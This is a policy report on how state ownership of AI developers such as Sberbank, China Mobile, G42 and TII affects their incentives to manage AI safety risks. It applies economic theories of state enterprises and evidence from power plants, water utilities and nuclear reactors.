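# Safety governance when frontier AI developers are state-owned enterprises

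## What counts as a state-owned AI developer

A state-owned AI developer is an organisation that builds large AI models and that a government owns or controls. The best-known AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google) are privately owned. The Russian state holds a bare majority of the shares in Sberbank, the country's largest bank, which trains a family of language models called GigaChat. In China, two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, train their own models. The main examples in the Gulf are G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), both in Abu Dhabi, and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

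People who write safety rules for AI developers have mostly had private companies in mind. These companies may fear lawsuits, regulators or worried investors. When a government owns the developer, the regulator and the largest investor are both part of the same state. That could make the developer more careful, since a state has citizens to protect, or less careful, since few people outside the state can force it to act safely. The effect depends heavily on how the state owns the company.

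### Ownership and control

A state-owned enterprise (SOE) is usually defined as any undertaking that national law recognises as an enterprise and in which the state exercises ownership or control. This definition comes from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024), a non-binding standard from an organisation of mostly rich countries.

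A state clearly controls a company when it ultimately holds most of the voting rights. The OECD also counts arrangements that give the state equivalent control, such as the power to appoint most of the board or the chief executive. A "golden share" (a special share with extra rights, often a veto) makes a company an SOE only if those rights give the state that degree of control. A minority stake can be enough if, for example, a shareholder agreement gives the state effective control. Genuine regulation normally doesn't count as control, so DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer, is not an SOE merely because Beijing regulates it.

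A company's share register may not show who controls it. In *Defining and capturing data on the ownership and control of state-owned enterprises*, the non-profit Open Ownership describes the French oil company Maurel & Prom, where a share carries a double vote once its owner has held it continuously for more than four years. A state could gain control of such a company by holding its existing shares for long enough. National definitions of "state-owned enterprise" also differ, so Arikan, Medina and Ruiz Casas applied a single definition to data on individual firms in *Building a global dataset on state-owned enterprises*.

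State ownership of AI developers takes five forms. Sberbank is a listed company with a state majority, and private investors trade the rest of its shares. China Mobile and China Telecom also have listed arms, but their parent groups answer to the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), an ownership entity, meaning a state body that exercises the government's rights as shareholder. Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. TII is a government research institute, and its *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* describes it as the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, is a private firm in which funds belonging to Chinese city governments have bought minority stakes. Where the state holds shares without control, "state-invested developer" is the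 more accurate term.

| Form | Developers |
| --- | --- |
| Listed company with a state majority | Sberbank |
| Enterprise held by a state holding body | China Mobile, China Telecom |
| Sovereign-fund company | Humain, G42 |
| Government research institute | TII |
| Private firm with state minority shareholders | Zhipu |

G42 is the hardest to classify. Its shareholders include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, and private investors such as Microsoft. The argument for state control rests less on the shares than on the chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. State control is therefore inferred from who runs the company, and someone who looked only at shareholdings might move G42 to the last row.

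TII is debatable for a different reason. The OECD counts a body created by statute as an SOE only if its purpose, or a large part of its activity, is economic, meaning that a private operator could in principle carry it out for profit. Private companies build language models for profit, but it is less clear whether an institute that gives many of its models away is doing business. The state clearly controls TII, though, and control is what matters for safety.

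### Frontier AI, safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges by AI developers. The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. The first sixteen signatories included G42, TII and Zhipu, but not Sberbank, China Mobile or China Telecom. Humain did not yet exist. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

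The pledges cover only "frontier AI", which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model can therefore stop qualifying within months, without changing, as newer models surpass it.

Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025, including G42's, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt.

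In G42's framework, for example, a model crosses one threshold if it could enable a person with only introductory experience in biology to develop a biological weapon, for instance by giving detailed advice. To apply a threshold like this, the developer tests the model before release, trying to draw out everything it can do, and compares the results with the threshold. If the model falls below it, the release can go ahead with ordinary precautions. If the model crosses it, the developer has to add protections, such as making the model refuse certain requests or guarding its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) more closely against theft. If no protection is good enough, the developer stops. Setting the threshold in advance matters because a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to conclude that the model is safe.

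The Seoul commitments set out the same logic at greater length. Signatories promise to:

- assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close each model comes to them;
- explain how they will keep risk below the thresholds;
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all, in the extreme case where no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold;
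- assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to this work;
- be open with the public about how they are carrying it out, unless that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and explain what part outsiders play in checking it.

In the text, the signatories' "home governments" may contribute to the thresholds and evaluations, and should receive details too sensitive to publish. For a state-owned developer, the home government is usually also the owner.

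### How far these developers are from the frontier

None of the state-owned developers with a recent independent score was at the frontier in late 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines results from nine evaluations, including office work, programming and physics problems, into an index. Its *LLM Leaderboard* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 in late November. JT-4.1 Flash, which China Mobile released that month, scored 19, against a median of 31 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *JT-4.1 Flash 236B A21B*. "Flash" usually marks the lighter version of a model, so China Mobile may have something stronger. Private Chinese developers scored much higher, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max at 43. Private Chinese companies also have trouble buying American chips, so that can't be the only thing holding China Mobile back.

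Abu Dhabi's K2 Horizon did about as well as China Mobile's model, at 18. It comes from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at MBZUAI, the emirate's AI university. IFM is a partner of G42, and in January 2026 the two released a reasoning model called K2 Think V2 with the American chip company Cerebras (MBZUAI, 2026). IFM rates K2 Horizon more highly. The model's documentation, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, describes it as competitive with closed frontier models on agentic tasks, which involve using tools and working through many steps. But the closed models in the documentation's table are lighter or mid-range ones, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and they scored between 17% and 23% on a test of research-level physics, compared with 8.6% for K2 Horizon.

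TII has lately put much of its effort into small models. Falcon's project page lists a score of 16 for Falcon-H1R 7B on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, a good result for a model with only seven billion parameters. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives a score of 51 for GPT-5.2, the leader at the time. Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. Humain's position is harder to judge. According to IT Brief New Zealand, TII has reported that its own small Arabic model beats Humain's ALLaM 7B on an Arabic leaderboard, but that is a rival's comparison of two small models on one language. China Telecom also has a model family, TeleChat, but figures comparing it with Claude Fable 5.2 are hard to find.

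Sberbank released GigaChat 4 in late November 2026 and placed it in the leading group of its own comparison with models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and the French company Mistral, according to Augmenation's press release *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026). The comparison included no American model, and it used Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 although Qwen4 Max was already on the market. In June, Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sberbank executive, acknowledged to Reuters that the national models Sberbank offers to build for friendly governments would at first be slower and "in some areas not as smart as Anthropic, Grok, or DeepSeek", as reported in Kohanets's *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains—but Excels at “Traditional Values”*, written for a Ukrainian state-backed outlet.

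If "frontier AI" in the Seoul commitments means models that match the most advanced ones, the commitments don't cover a model that scores 19 when the leader scores 65. A developer with only such models could then sign them in good faith and have no obligations under them.

### Why their governance matters anyway

A given ability remains roughly as dangerous after the frontier has moved past it. METR recounts that OpenAI judged in early 2025 that its deep research system, before OpenAI added safeguards, was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. That system is old by the standards of December 2026, so a developer can trail the leaders by well over a year and still have a model that needs careful testing. This doesn't show that GigaChat 4 or JT-4.1 Flash has any such ability, and somebody would have to test them to find out.

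The stakes are higher when the developer gives the model away. Sberbank released GigaChat 4 as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run its trained parameters. The licence lets users modify the model and build it into commercial products. Users can also train the safeguards out of it, and Sberbank can't recall the copies if a dangerous ability is discovered later. It is unclear how many people will download GigaChat 4, but Hugging Face's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the download page for one version of the previous model, showed 1,308 downloads in a month. Not all state-owned developers release their weights. China Mobile, for example, keeps those of JT-4.1 Flash private.

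Developers that trail can also gain ground quickly. On Sberbank's own tests, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra solved 8.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and its successor, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, solved 42.6%, just behind DeepSeek V3.2, a model from late 2025. Moonshot AI, a private company, went further when its open-weight Kimi K3 ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Claude Fable 5, which means training it on the stronger model's answers. Although this is an accusation and not a finding, distillation is a real shortcut, and state-owned developers could use it too.

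The owners differ greatly in money and computing power. The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026) reported that China Mobile claims more than 107 exaflops of AI computing capacity. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, which developers commonly use for training, it equals roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though much of the capacity presumably serves customers and is never used to train a model. Sberbank works on a smaller scale. Experts put the cost of developing its new model at 4–6 billion roubles (very roughly $50–70 million), according to the Russian business daily Ведомости's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026). Western sanctions keep Sberbank from getting the best foreign chips, and in May 2026 its head, Herman Gref, was discussing the purchase of Chinese ones.

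A state that owns an AI developer has an obvious supplier of models for its own offices and infrastructure. China Mobile counts more than 5,000 AI projects, including one in water management, and leads a shared AI platform that SASAC unveiled for other central state enterprises. Kohanets reports that President Vladimir Putin has named Russia as one of three countries that can build their own AI for sensitive uses such as government operations and defence. Sberbank is offering to build such systems for other governments as well. A fault in one of these models could affect people who never chose to use it, and it may matter little to them that a stronger model exists in California.

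## How state ownership changes the incentives to manage risk

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a finished model must delay the release or accept the risk. Delay costs money and may displease whoever wanted the model by a certain date. If the developer goes ahead and something goes wrong, much of the harm falls on people who had no say. In the 1980s and 1990s, economists developed theories of how ownership affects such choices. They had steelworks, banks and prisons in mind, so applying their theories to AI developers takes some inference.

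### Political goals

In *Politicians and Firms* (1994), the economists Shleifer and Vishny argued that politicians use the firms they control to win support. French politicians chose to build the Concorde instead of an airliner with a wider market, and Italian state firms put factories in the south, where the ruling party had its voters. This argument challenges economists' traditional view that public enterprises cure market failures. On that view, a government that cares about a town would run a steelworks more cleanly than a private owner who ignores the smoke. Shleifer and Vishny add that public enterprises in Eastern Europe were often among the worst polluters, although this doesn't settle how safe state firms are in general.

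In their model, a politician and a manager bargain over what a firm does. The politician wants something unprofitable, such as jobs for supporters, and can offer subsidies in return. The manager represents the private shareholders and wants profit. The outcome depends on who decides what the firm does (control rights) and who receives the profit (cash-flow rights). Owners normally have both, but a government can separate them.

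| | Treasury receives most of the profit | Private shareholders receive most of the profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politician decides | Conventional state firm | Heavily regulated firm |
| Manager decides | State firm run on commercial lines | Private firm |

One result is surprising. Suppose a firm earns $100m a year and a politician controls it. If private shareholders own the whole firm, the politician can load it with $100m of political work before it needs any subsidy. If the Treasury owns the firm, the first dollar of political work already comes out of public funds, and the finance ministry may object. Without bribery, then, a heavily regulated private firm can end up serving political goals more than a state firm does. (With unlimited bribery, ownership makes no difference to what the firm does, because the two sides simply pay each other until they reach the same result.)

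For political reasons, a government that owns an AI developer might ask it to release a national language model by a set date or provide cheap service to ministries. The government could instead make safety the goal. But a politician who needs support has a reason to prefer results that people notice, and people notice a launch more readily than the prevention of an accident.

Private developers that depend on their government for chips, contracts or permission to operate are open to the same pressure, whether they are in Hangzhou or San Francisco. Sberbank falls between state-owned and private developers because private investors own almost half of it, so a politician who directs the bank is partly spending their money.

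### Targets that crowd out safety

Managers of state firms often have several goals, some much easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate the problem with the example of schoolteachers. Teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores will spend more time on what the test covers and less on curiosity or clear writing. Some may even cheat. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers to a state test.

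In the formal model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, written together as t. The employer sets rates of pay α for the results it can measure, so as to maximise

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

where B is the benefit of the work and C is what the effort costs the employee. The last term is the cost of making pay depend partly on luck. It grows with the employee's dislike of risk, r, and with the errors in the measurements, Σ. The employee then chooses whichever mix of effort pays best. It follows that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same time. In some cases a fixed salary is best, even though the employer could measure part of the work perfectly well.

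An AI developer can measure launches, benchmark scores and customer numbers more easily than safety, since a year without an accident may reflect care or luck. When promotion depends on launches, every week a manager spends on testing therefore hurts their chances. State ownership can make this worse by adding other goals that are easy to measure, such as the number of AI projects in other state enterprises.

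But strong rewards for measurable results are at least as common in private companies as in state-owned ones. A start-up that pays its staff in shares gives them a large financial stake in the next launch, while a state institute with fixed salaries comes closer to the muted incentives that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. How a state pays and promotes its managers may therefore matter more than its ownership of the firm.

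Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two other remedies. An employer can split the work, giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure and another person the rest. It can also restrict what people may do when it can't reward them for doing the right thing. A developer could apply both by having a separate team test each model and by forbidding release until that team agrees. This works only if the person who wants the launch can't overrule or dismiss the testers.

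### Losses that someone else covers

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that firms in socialist economies paid little attention to losses because they expected the state to cover them. In Kornai (1986), *The Soft Budget Constraint*, the more confident a firm is that someone else will pay for its overspending, the softer its budget. The help can be subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. Because softness depends on what the firm believes, a state can soften a budget without ever paying for a rescue.

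A government might not refuse to pay, because refusing can be irrational once it has already spent money on a project. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) show this in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, using a model in which good projects take one period, bad ones take two, and a bank can't tell them apart at the start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each period costs $100m and a finished bad project is worth $120m. Nobody would knowingly pay $200m for that, but once the first $100m is spent, it makes sense to spend another $100m to get $120m back. People with bad projects can foresee this, so they apply for the money.

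If two banks split the lending, the first bank's monitoring still raises the project's value, but it monitors less closely because it has to share the proceeds with the second. The finished project may then be worth only $90m. Neither bank will refinance a project worth that little, so people with bad projects stop applying. A state that is its developer's only funder is in the position of the single bank. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that the problem gets worse if the single funder cares about society as a whole instead of its own profit.

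Officials may also have personal reasons to keep funding a failing state firm. According to Guriev's *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, bureaucrats who supervise such firms prefer to keep them running and gamble on a recovery, because selling them would expose the bureaucrats' own failure. An official who had championed a national AI model would have a similar reason to play down a dangerous test result.

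The effect on safety depends on which losses the state covers. If it pays compensation after accidents, managers have less reason to prevent them. If it covers the cost of delay but holds managers responsible for accidents, a soft budget helps, since the firm can spend an extra six months on testing without risking bankruptcy.

Private companies can also escape losses. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so if a company worth $1bn causes $5bn of harm, at least $4bn falls on someone else. An AI laboratory inside a rich technology company may expect its parent to cover its losses.

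### Savings that no contract can forbid

The theory most favourable to public ownership starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a private contractor. The manager of the service, say a prison, can put effort into improving quality or into cutting costs, which tends to lower quality. The contract is too vague to rule out the harmful savings, so the prison's owner decides whatever it leaves open.

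Suppose a prison could save $10m by training its guards less, and that this would do $9m of harm. A private contractor keeps the $10m and ignores the harm. A public manager needs approval from the government, which does count the harm, so the manager and the government have a net gain of only $1m to divide. The manager's share is λ/2, which is at most half, where λ is 1 if the government can't do without the manager and falls towards 0 as the manager becomes easier to replace.

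| | What counts when cutting costs | What counts when improving quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best for society | Saving minus harm | The whole gain |
| Private contractor | The whole saving | Half the gain |
| Public manager | λ/2 × (saving minus harm) | λ/2 × the gain |

Private contractors cut costs too eagerly, while public managers do too little to cut costs or improve quality. Public ownership is better if the harm from cost-cutting almost cancels the savings, and either there is little to gain from new ways of improving quality or public managers have nearly as strong a reason to look for them as private contractors do. Private ownership is better if cost-cutting does little harm, as in rubbish collection, or if there is little room to cut costs and public managers have weak incentives.

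Hart and colleagues think prisons fit the case for public ownership fairly well. They describe a New Jersey detention centre that a company called ESMOR ran for the American immigration service. ESMOR won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages, and the contract's wording allowed it to hire former warehouse guards. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

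The case for public ownership only partly applies to frontier AI. Skipping a safety test saves a little money but could do enormous harm, in ways that no contract lists in advance. But new ideas matter a great deal in AI, and civil servants may have weaker incentives to pursue them. The theory therefore doesn't clearly favor public or private ownership of frontier AI developers, just as it doesn't for schools.

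Weapons may be a more useful comparison. Cutting corners on a missile is dangerous too, but an army can specify how the missile must perform and then test it, so Hart and colleagues favour private suppliers. If evaluators could test an AI model for dangerous abilities as reliably, a government could put safety requirements into a contract or a law and worry less about who owns the developer. The capability thresholds in safety frameworks are an attempt to do this, but the tests they depend on are far from reliable.

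Hart and colleagues also assume at first that the government is honest and cares about quality. When they drop this assumption, they find two opposite biases. Corrupt politicians privatise too much, because a buyer will pay a larger bribe for a prison than a warden will pay for a job they could easily lose. Politicians who reward supporters with jobs privatise too little.

Most state-owned AI developers are not much like a government department. TII, a public research institute, is the closest to the public prison. Sberbank, by contrast, has its own executives and private shareholders, who want lower costs.

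### When the owner is also the regulator

If a regulator fines a private company $50m, the shareholders are $50m poorer. If the state owns the whole company, the money goes from the state's company to the state's treasury, and the owner is no worse off. Private shareholders own almost half of Sberbank, so they would bear almost half of a fine. Managers of a state-owned company might still mind a fine if it affected their pay or careers, but the pressure from the owner is weak.

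Publicity can be a bigger problem than money. A regulator that announces a serious fault in a state-owned model lowers the value of a public asset and embarrasses the officials who backed it, possibly including the regulator's own minister. Sheikh Tahnoun is both the chairman of G42 and the UAE's national security adviser, so an Emirati official who thought a G42 model threatened national security could end up reporting it to the head of the company.

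The Seoul commitments make it harder to secure outside scrutiny of state-owned developers, because they let a developer give its home government details it won't publish. A private company that does this shows the details to at least one outsider, but a state-owned developer may be showing them only to its owner.

A state can reduce the conflict by putting ownership and regulation in separate bodies under different ministers. Ownership also helps oversight, because state-appointed directors can ask to see test results without a court order. Regulators of private companies fail as well. ESMOR, a private contractor to the immigration service, told its guards not to share information with immigration officials on site and encouraged the service to reassign an official who had complained. The service owned no shares in ESMOR, but it still didn't do all it could to enforce the contract.

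### The case for a state owner

A government suffers from a large accident whether or not it owns the company responsible. It loses tax revenue and has to deal with full hospitals and angry citizens. A private shareholder loses only what the courts or the market take from the company. State ownership therefore lets a government that already bears much of the harm decide how much risk to take, at least when the harm happens at home.

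*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) supports part of this argument. It models two AI firms that choose between racing and slowing down together. If the danger is low, they race. At intermediate levels of danger either outcome can last, and at high levels only slowing down can. If the firms take any of society's losses into account, they are bound to race under fewer conditions.

A state can also be more patient than private investors. Its developer may have no shareholders who want growth by the next quarter, and a government can plan for decades if it chooses to. Dewatripont and Maskin find that dispersed lenders are good at stopping bad projects but also discourage good ones that pay off slowly. They suggest that this may help explain why German and Japanese firms, which relied more on large banks, seemed less short-sighted than American and British ones. A funder who can keep funding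 a slow project can also keep funding a bad one, so patience and the soft budget have the same source. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also links patience to safety, because firms that care more about the future are more likely to slow down.

The last advantage of state ownership is that the government can act quickly. Hart and colleagues illustrate this with nuclear weapons. If a government suspects a general of treason, it can dismiss the general at once, but with a private army it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might be too late. Similarly, a state that owns an AI developer could stop a training run on suspicion alone, while a regulator might first need a law, evidence and perhaps a judge.

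*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI unless they prepare, for instance by tracking AI chips and staying informed about what models can do. A state that owns the data centre is better placed to do both. But it still can't recall an open-weight model after release, and it can order a launch as easily as a halt.

### A worked example

The following example is illustrative, and none of its numbers describe a real developer. A firm has a finished model and must decide whether to delay its release for more safety work. It delays if

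p × L × s × (1 − b) > c + m

Here p is the probability of an accident if the firm releases now, L is the total harm the accident would do, and s is the share of that harm the firm's owner bears. b is the chance that the firm is spared the cost, as when Kornai's firm expects the state to pay. On the other side, c is the cost of delay and m is the political reward for releasing on time, expressed in money.

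Suppose that going ahead without delay has a 2% chance (p) of causing $5bn of harm (L), and that waiting costs the firm $20m (c). The expected harm to everyone is then $100m, five times the cost of waiting, so society would always want the firm to delay.

| Situation | s | b | m | Expected loss | Cost of delay plus political reward | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner bears a modest share | 0.3 | 0 | $0 | $30m | $20m | Delay |
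| The state may cover the loss | 0.3 | 0.6 | $0 | $12m | $20m | Release |
| The owner also bears most of the harm | 0.8 | 0.6 | $0 | $32m | $20m | Delay |
| The state also rewards punctuality | 0.8 | 0.6 | $15m | $32m | $35m | Release |

The first row could describe a private company that expects to pay for about a third of the harm. Under state ownership, a soft budget makes the firm careless, an owner that bears most of the harm makes it careful again, and a modest political reward is enough to make it careless once more. In the third row, the margin against release is only $12m, so any larger political reward leads to a release.

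The example treats the owner and the managers as one decision-maker, which hides the biggest problem, that managers can have little reason to be careful even when the government has strong reasons. The share s belongs to the owner, while b describes what happens to the firm. If the government makes the decision, rescuing the firm does not reduce its loss, because it pays for the rescue. The expected loss in the third and fourth rows would then be $80m, and the firm would delay in both. If the managers decide, the suffering of citizens affects their choice only to the extent that they care about it or the government would punish them for it.

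The example also assumes that everyone knows p, the chance of a serious AI accident. In practice, estimates vary widely, and a manager who wants to release the model can pick a low one. If the manager uses 1% instead of 2%, the expected loss in the third row falls to $16m and the firm releases the model.

Delay may not remove all the risk, because it helps only if someone uses the time to find and fix faults. The firm may also have options between full release and delay, such as offering the model to a few customers while keeping its weights private. A private company's m is not always zero, because its executives may want government contracts or good publicity.

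### Harm abroad and rivalry between states

The case for a state owner depends on s being large, but a state mostly bears the harm that happens at home. If an accident harmed people evenly around the world, China's share of the harm, based on population, would be about 17%, Russia's a little under 2%, and the United Arab Emirates' roughly 0.1%. With Russia's share in the example and no soft budget, the expected loss is only about $2m, so the firm goes ahead with the release. Private shareholders don't necessarily do better, although a company with offices and assets in many countries might have to pay for harm there too.

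A state's share of the harm matters less as the total harm grows. If L were $5 trillion instead of $5bn, even a 0.1% share would give an expected loss of $100m, enough to justify the delay. Harm abroad therefore weakens a state's incentives most when the accident is serious but limited, for example when criminals use the model to rob foreign banks. Some governments may hardly count harm to people in a rival country.

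Rivalry can make a state race even when it would bear all the losses from a catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A laboratory that arrives early has a better chance of winning the market, but a catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain. The baseline has three laboratories and takes its starting risk of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

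| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each laboratory counts a third of the danger it adds, and they compete | 50% | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger it adds, and they still compete | 3.1% | 33% |
| Each counts a third, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule binds all of them | 0.06% | 6% |

A state that bears all the harm from its own developer is in roughly the position of the second row. Counting all the danger cuts the risk by more than half, which is a point in favour of state ownership, but competition keeps the risk at more than five times the level under a common rule. Gan explains the difference by how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a laboratory accepts it. The required reduction is 8.3% for a racing laboratory, 2.75% for one that counts all the danger it adds,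 and 0.25% under a common rule. These figures describe a period in which AI is automating AI research, so they are of little use for assessing GigaChat today, but a weaker developer could face the same conflict between caution and competition.

A state could get the benefits of a common rule by owning every competitor, but none of the states discussed here does. Even the Chinese government does not own the country's private developers or the American developers ahead of them. *Gan* also finds that restraint by a single laboratory achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

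*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to states. In its model, two governments each decide whether to race towards superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost everything) or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far ahead one side is, how much the winner gains, how bad a loss of control would be and how certain it is that superintelligence is possible.

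If both governments think a loss of control would be bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest, without needing to trust the other. This is the strongest form of the argument for state ownership. If they are less afraid and nearly level, both race to avoid being overtaken. If one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up. That last case is a concern for state-owned developers, since all those with a recent independent score trail the frontier. However, Russia and the Gulf states may have so little chance of winning that they care more about not depending on American or Chinese models, which is a reason to build AI but a weaker reason to cut corners on safety.

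State ownership can make rival countries nervous. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises the concern that other countries could see a national AI project as a threat to their security and respond by racing, with less attention to safety. Private companies also face strong pressure to move fast, so the difference is one of degree, but a foreign government may more readily believe that a company has commercial motives than that a state does. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that a government project without enough caution and security could harm national security more than leaving development to private companies.

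Governments could agree to slow AI development together. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a country that holds back alone is exposed to progress abroad, and that rules that slow only domestic developers can raise global risk. An agreement between two countries benefits both, but it lasts only while each would still have time to respond if the other secretly broke it. In one example from the paper, voluntary cooperation holds for just under 19 months. Cheaper monitoring, faster responses and safety commitments that each side can verify would make cooperation last longer.

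## Safety records of publicly owned firms in other hazardous industries

In older hazardous industries where governments and private companies do the same work, the evidence on whether state owners are more careful is mixed. In the United States, public power plants, hospitals and water utilities break environmental law slightly more often than private ones. In China, large state coal mines had far fewer deaths per tonne of coal than small local mines, although the two groups differed in much more than ownership.

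### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) studies two American laws that apply to both public and private facilities. For the Clean Air Act, the data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the power plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, the data cover 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of these utilities.

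Public facilities may be larger than private ones or serve poorer areas, so Konisky and Teodoro compared the two using regressions that adjusted for facility size, past violations, state and year, as well as incomes, unemployment and ethnicity in the surrounding county.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
| --- | --- |
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act in a year | 9% more likely |
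| Serious or persistent breach of the Clean Air Act | 20% more likely |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more |
| Monitoring violations by water utilities | 29% more |
| Fine after a breach of the Clean Air Act | 20% less likely |
| Formal action against a water utility after a violation | 3 percentage points less likely, but possibly by chance |

The percentages make the gaps look larger than they are. In a typical year, about 11 in every 100 power plants and hospitals broke the Clean Air Act, and public ownership added roughly one more violator per 100.

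The largest gap in violations is in monitoring. A water utility commits a health violation when its water contains too much of a contaminant or it fails to treat the water as required, and a dirty river can be part of the cause. It commits a monitoring violation when its staff take too few samples, analyse them badly or report problems late. Konisky and Teodoro consider monitoring violations the better sign of how ownership affects compliance, because managers have almost complete control over monitoring. Skipping a promised test or delaying the report of its results would be a similar failure by an AI developer.

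Konisky and Teodoro attribute the gaps to politics. A private firm can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay. Public bodies also have a better chance of escaping the rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption through legislation. A state that wanted its own AI model released on time could change the rules in the same way.

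There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the Clean Air Act sample to all the large facilities in the federal data, the compliance gap was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the variety of facilities in the larger sample, which is plausible, but it means the original result may not hold outside power plants and hospitals. Public facilities may also take on harder work, such as supplying places that no private company wants to serve. An earlier study of drinking water by Wallsten and Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that its detailed results broadly agree with theirs.

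The records include only violations that officials noticed and wrote down, so if officials are more lenient with public facilities, the true gap is wider than the measured one. Most of the public owners were local governments, which held 302 of the 346 public power plants, and a town's water board has little in common with a listed bank like Sberbank.

According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky sees remedies besides privatisation, including stronger incentives for public agencies and more help with compliance.

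### American nuclear reactors

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) examines what happened to safety after the sales. The study tests the effect of profit incentives, not state ownership, because most of the sellers were also private companies. In the United States, "public utilities" include private companies that serve the public at regulated prices.

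Regulators let utilities charge enough to cover their costs, so an idle reactor did its owner limited financial harm. Companies that later took over reactors sold electricity at market prices and lost money whenever a reactor stopped. Some policymakers feared that these companies would compromise safety to keep the reactors running.

Hausman compared changes in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept, to separate the effect of the sales from national trends. By this method, the sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes that pointed to a malfunction, and fewer serious enforcement actions against them. Their workers also received less radiation. Output rose by 10 percentage points at the same time, so the safety gains did not come from running the reactors less.

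The improvement may be smaller than this suggests. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. The effect was smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman's *Comment* (2019) responds to the criticisms. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, the sales did not make the reactors measurably less safe, as the policymakers had feared they would.

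Something besides profit may also have changed. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) notes that most companies in the old system owned only one or two reactors. A buyer with a whole fleet can move experienced staff between sites and apply the lessons from a fault at one site to the others, whether or not it is run for profit.

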